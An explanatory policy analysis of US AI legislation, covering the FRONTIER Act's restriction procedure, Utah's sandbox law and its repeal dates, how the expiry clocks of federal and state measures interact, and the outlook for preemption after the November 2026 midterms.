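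The secretary would still make the decisions at nearly every stage. The department that issued a provisional order would also hold the hearing on it, and courts could hear only constitutional claims against the order until a final one replaced it. The bill would make this procedure the only way for federal officials to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. An official who wanted to avoid the procedure might give a different reason for the restriction, such as keeping technology from a foreign army.

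### Utah's repeal date

When Cruz presented his bill, he cited Utah, which set up a regulatory sandbox for all industries in 2021, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Sen. Cruz Unveils AI Policy Framework to Strengthen American AI Leadership*. Utah's legislature also put an end date on its AI law, the Artificial Intelligence Policy Act of 2024 (S.B. 149). The act required some businesses to disclose when customers were dealing with AI, and created a state office that could grant companies temporary relief from state rules. The act was due for repeal on 1 May 2025, a year after it took effect. In 2025 the legislature moved the date to 1 July 2027 (S.B. 332) and narrowed the disclosure duty (S.B. 226).

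One year was probably too short to learn whether Utah's law worked, but the expiry date made legislators review it while it was still new. They kept the law, amended it and gave themselves two more annual sessions before the next deadline. If Congress had passed the ten-year block on state AI laws, Utah might have had to decide whether to renew rules it had been unable to enforce.

Fiefia wanted Utah to go further with HB 286, which would have required the largest developers to publish safety plans and report incidents. The bill passed a House committee without dissent, then died in the state senate after the White House called it "unfixable", according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). Fiefia plans to reintroduce it in 2027, but Section 9 of the FRONTIER Act, as introduced, would override most of it.

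### What each clock would end

| Measure | Longest term | What happens if nobody acts |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 bar on state AI laws | 10 years | States can enforce their laws again |
| Bar in the June 2026 draft | 3 years | States can regulate AI development again |
| SANDBOX Act waiver | 10 years, with renewals | The company must follow the ordinary rules |
| Risk Evaluation Act | 7 years | Federal testing ends |
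| FRONTIER Act final order | 90 days, renewable without limit | The developer can resume |

The same companies would want some of these provisions to expire and others to be extended. They would lobby to extend a bar on state laws or a waiver, because they would benefit from either. Federal testing would be a burden on them, so they could wait for it to expire.

Congress also has to consider how the expiry dates of different measures fit together. The budget bill became law on 4 July 2025, so its proposed ten-year bar on state AI laws would have lasted until 4 July 2035. In the example above, federal testing would have ended on 1 March 2034. For the 16 months in between, the largest developers would have faced neither federal testing nor most state AI laws, a gap Congress might never have chosen deliberately.

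### After the midterm elections

In November 2026 Democrats won both houses of Congress, with at least 259 seats to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). Sponsors of bills that the current Congress does not pass before it ends on 3 January 2027 would have to reintroduce them in the next Congress. Democrats will still be four votes short of the 60 they usually need to end a filibuster in the Senate, and President Trump can veto what they pass.

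A new bar on state AI laws now looks less likely. On 19 November, Trahan published an outline of a revised FRONTIER Act that would override only state laws weaker than the federal one. The full text is not yet public, and Obernolte has not agreed to the changes. Three days after the outline appeared, the country's governors called for a national framework that preserves state authority, according to PYMNTS's *Governors Urge Congress to Preserve State Authority in National AI Framework*. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, notes that Amodei also wants federal law mainly to set minimum standards that states can exceed.

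A federal floor needs an end date less, because a state that finds the national rules too weak can pass stricter ones at any time. But a floor would not give companies the single set of rules they want. It also would not always be obvious which state laws are more protective. A state might require more frequent audits than the federal law but give companies longer to report an incident. If Congress does not explain how to compare the two laws, companies will probably ask the courts to decide.
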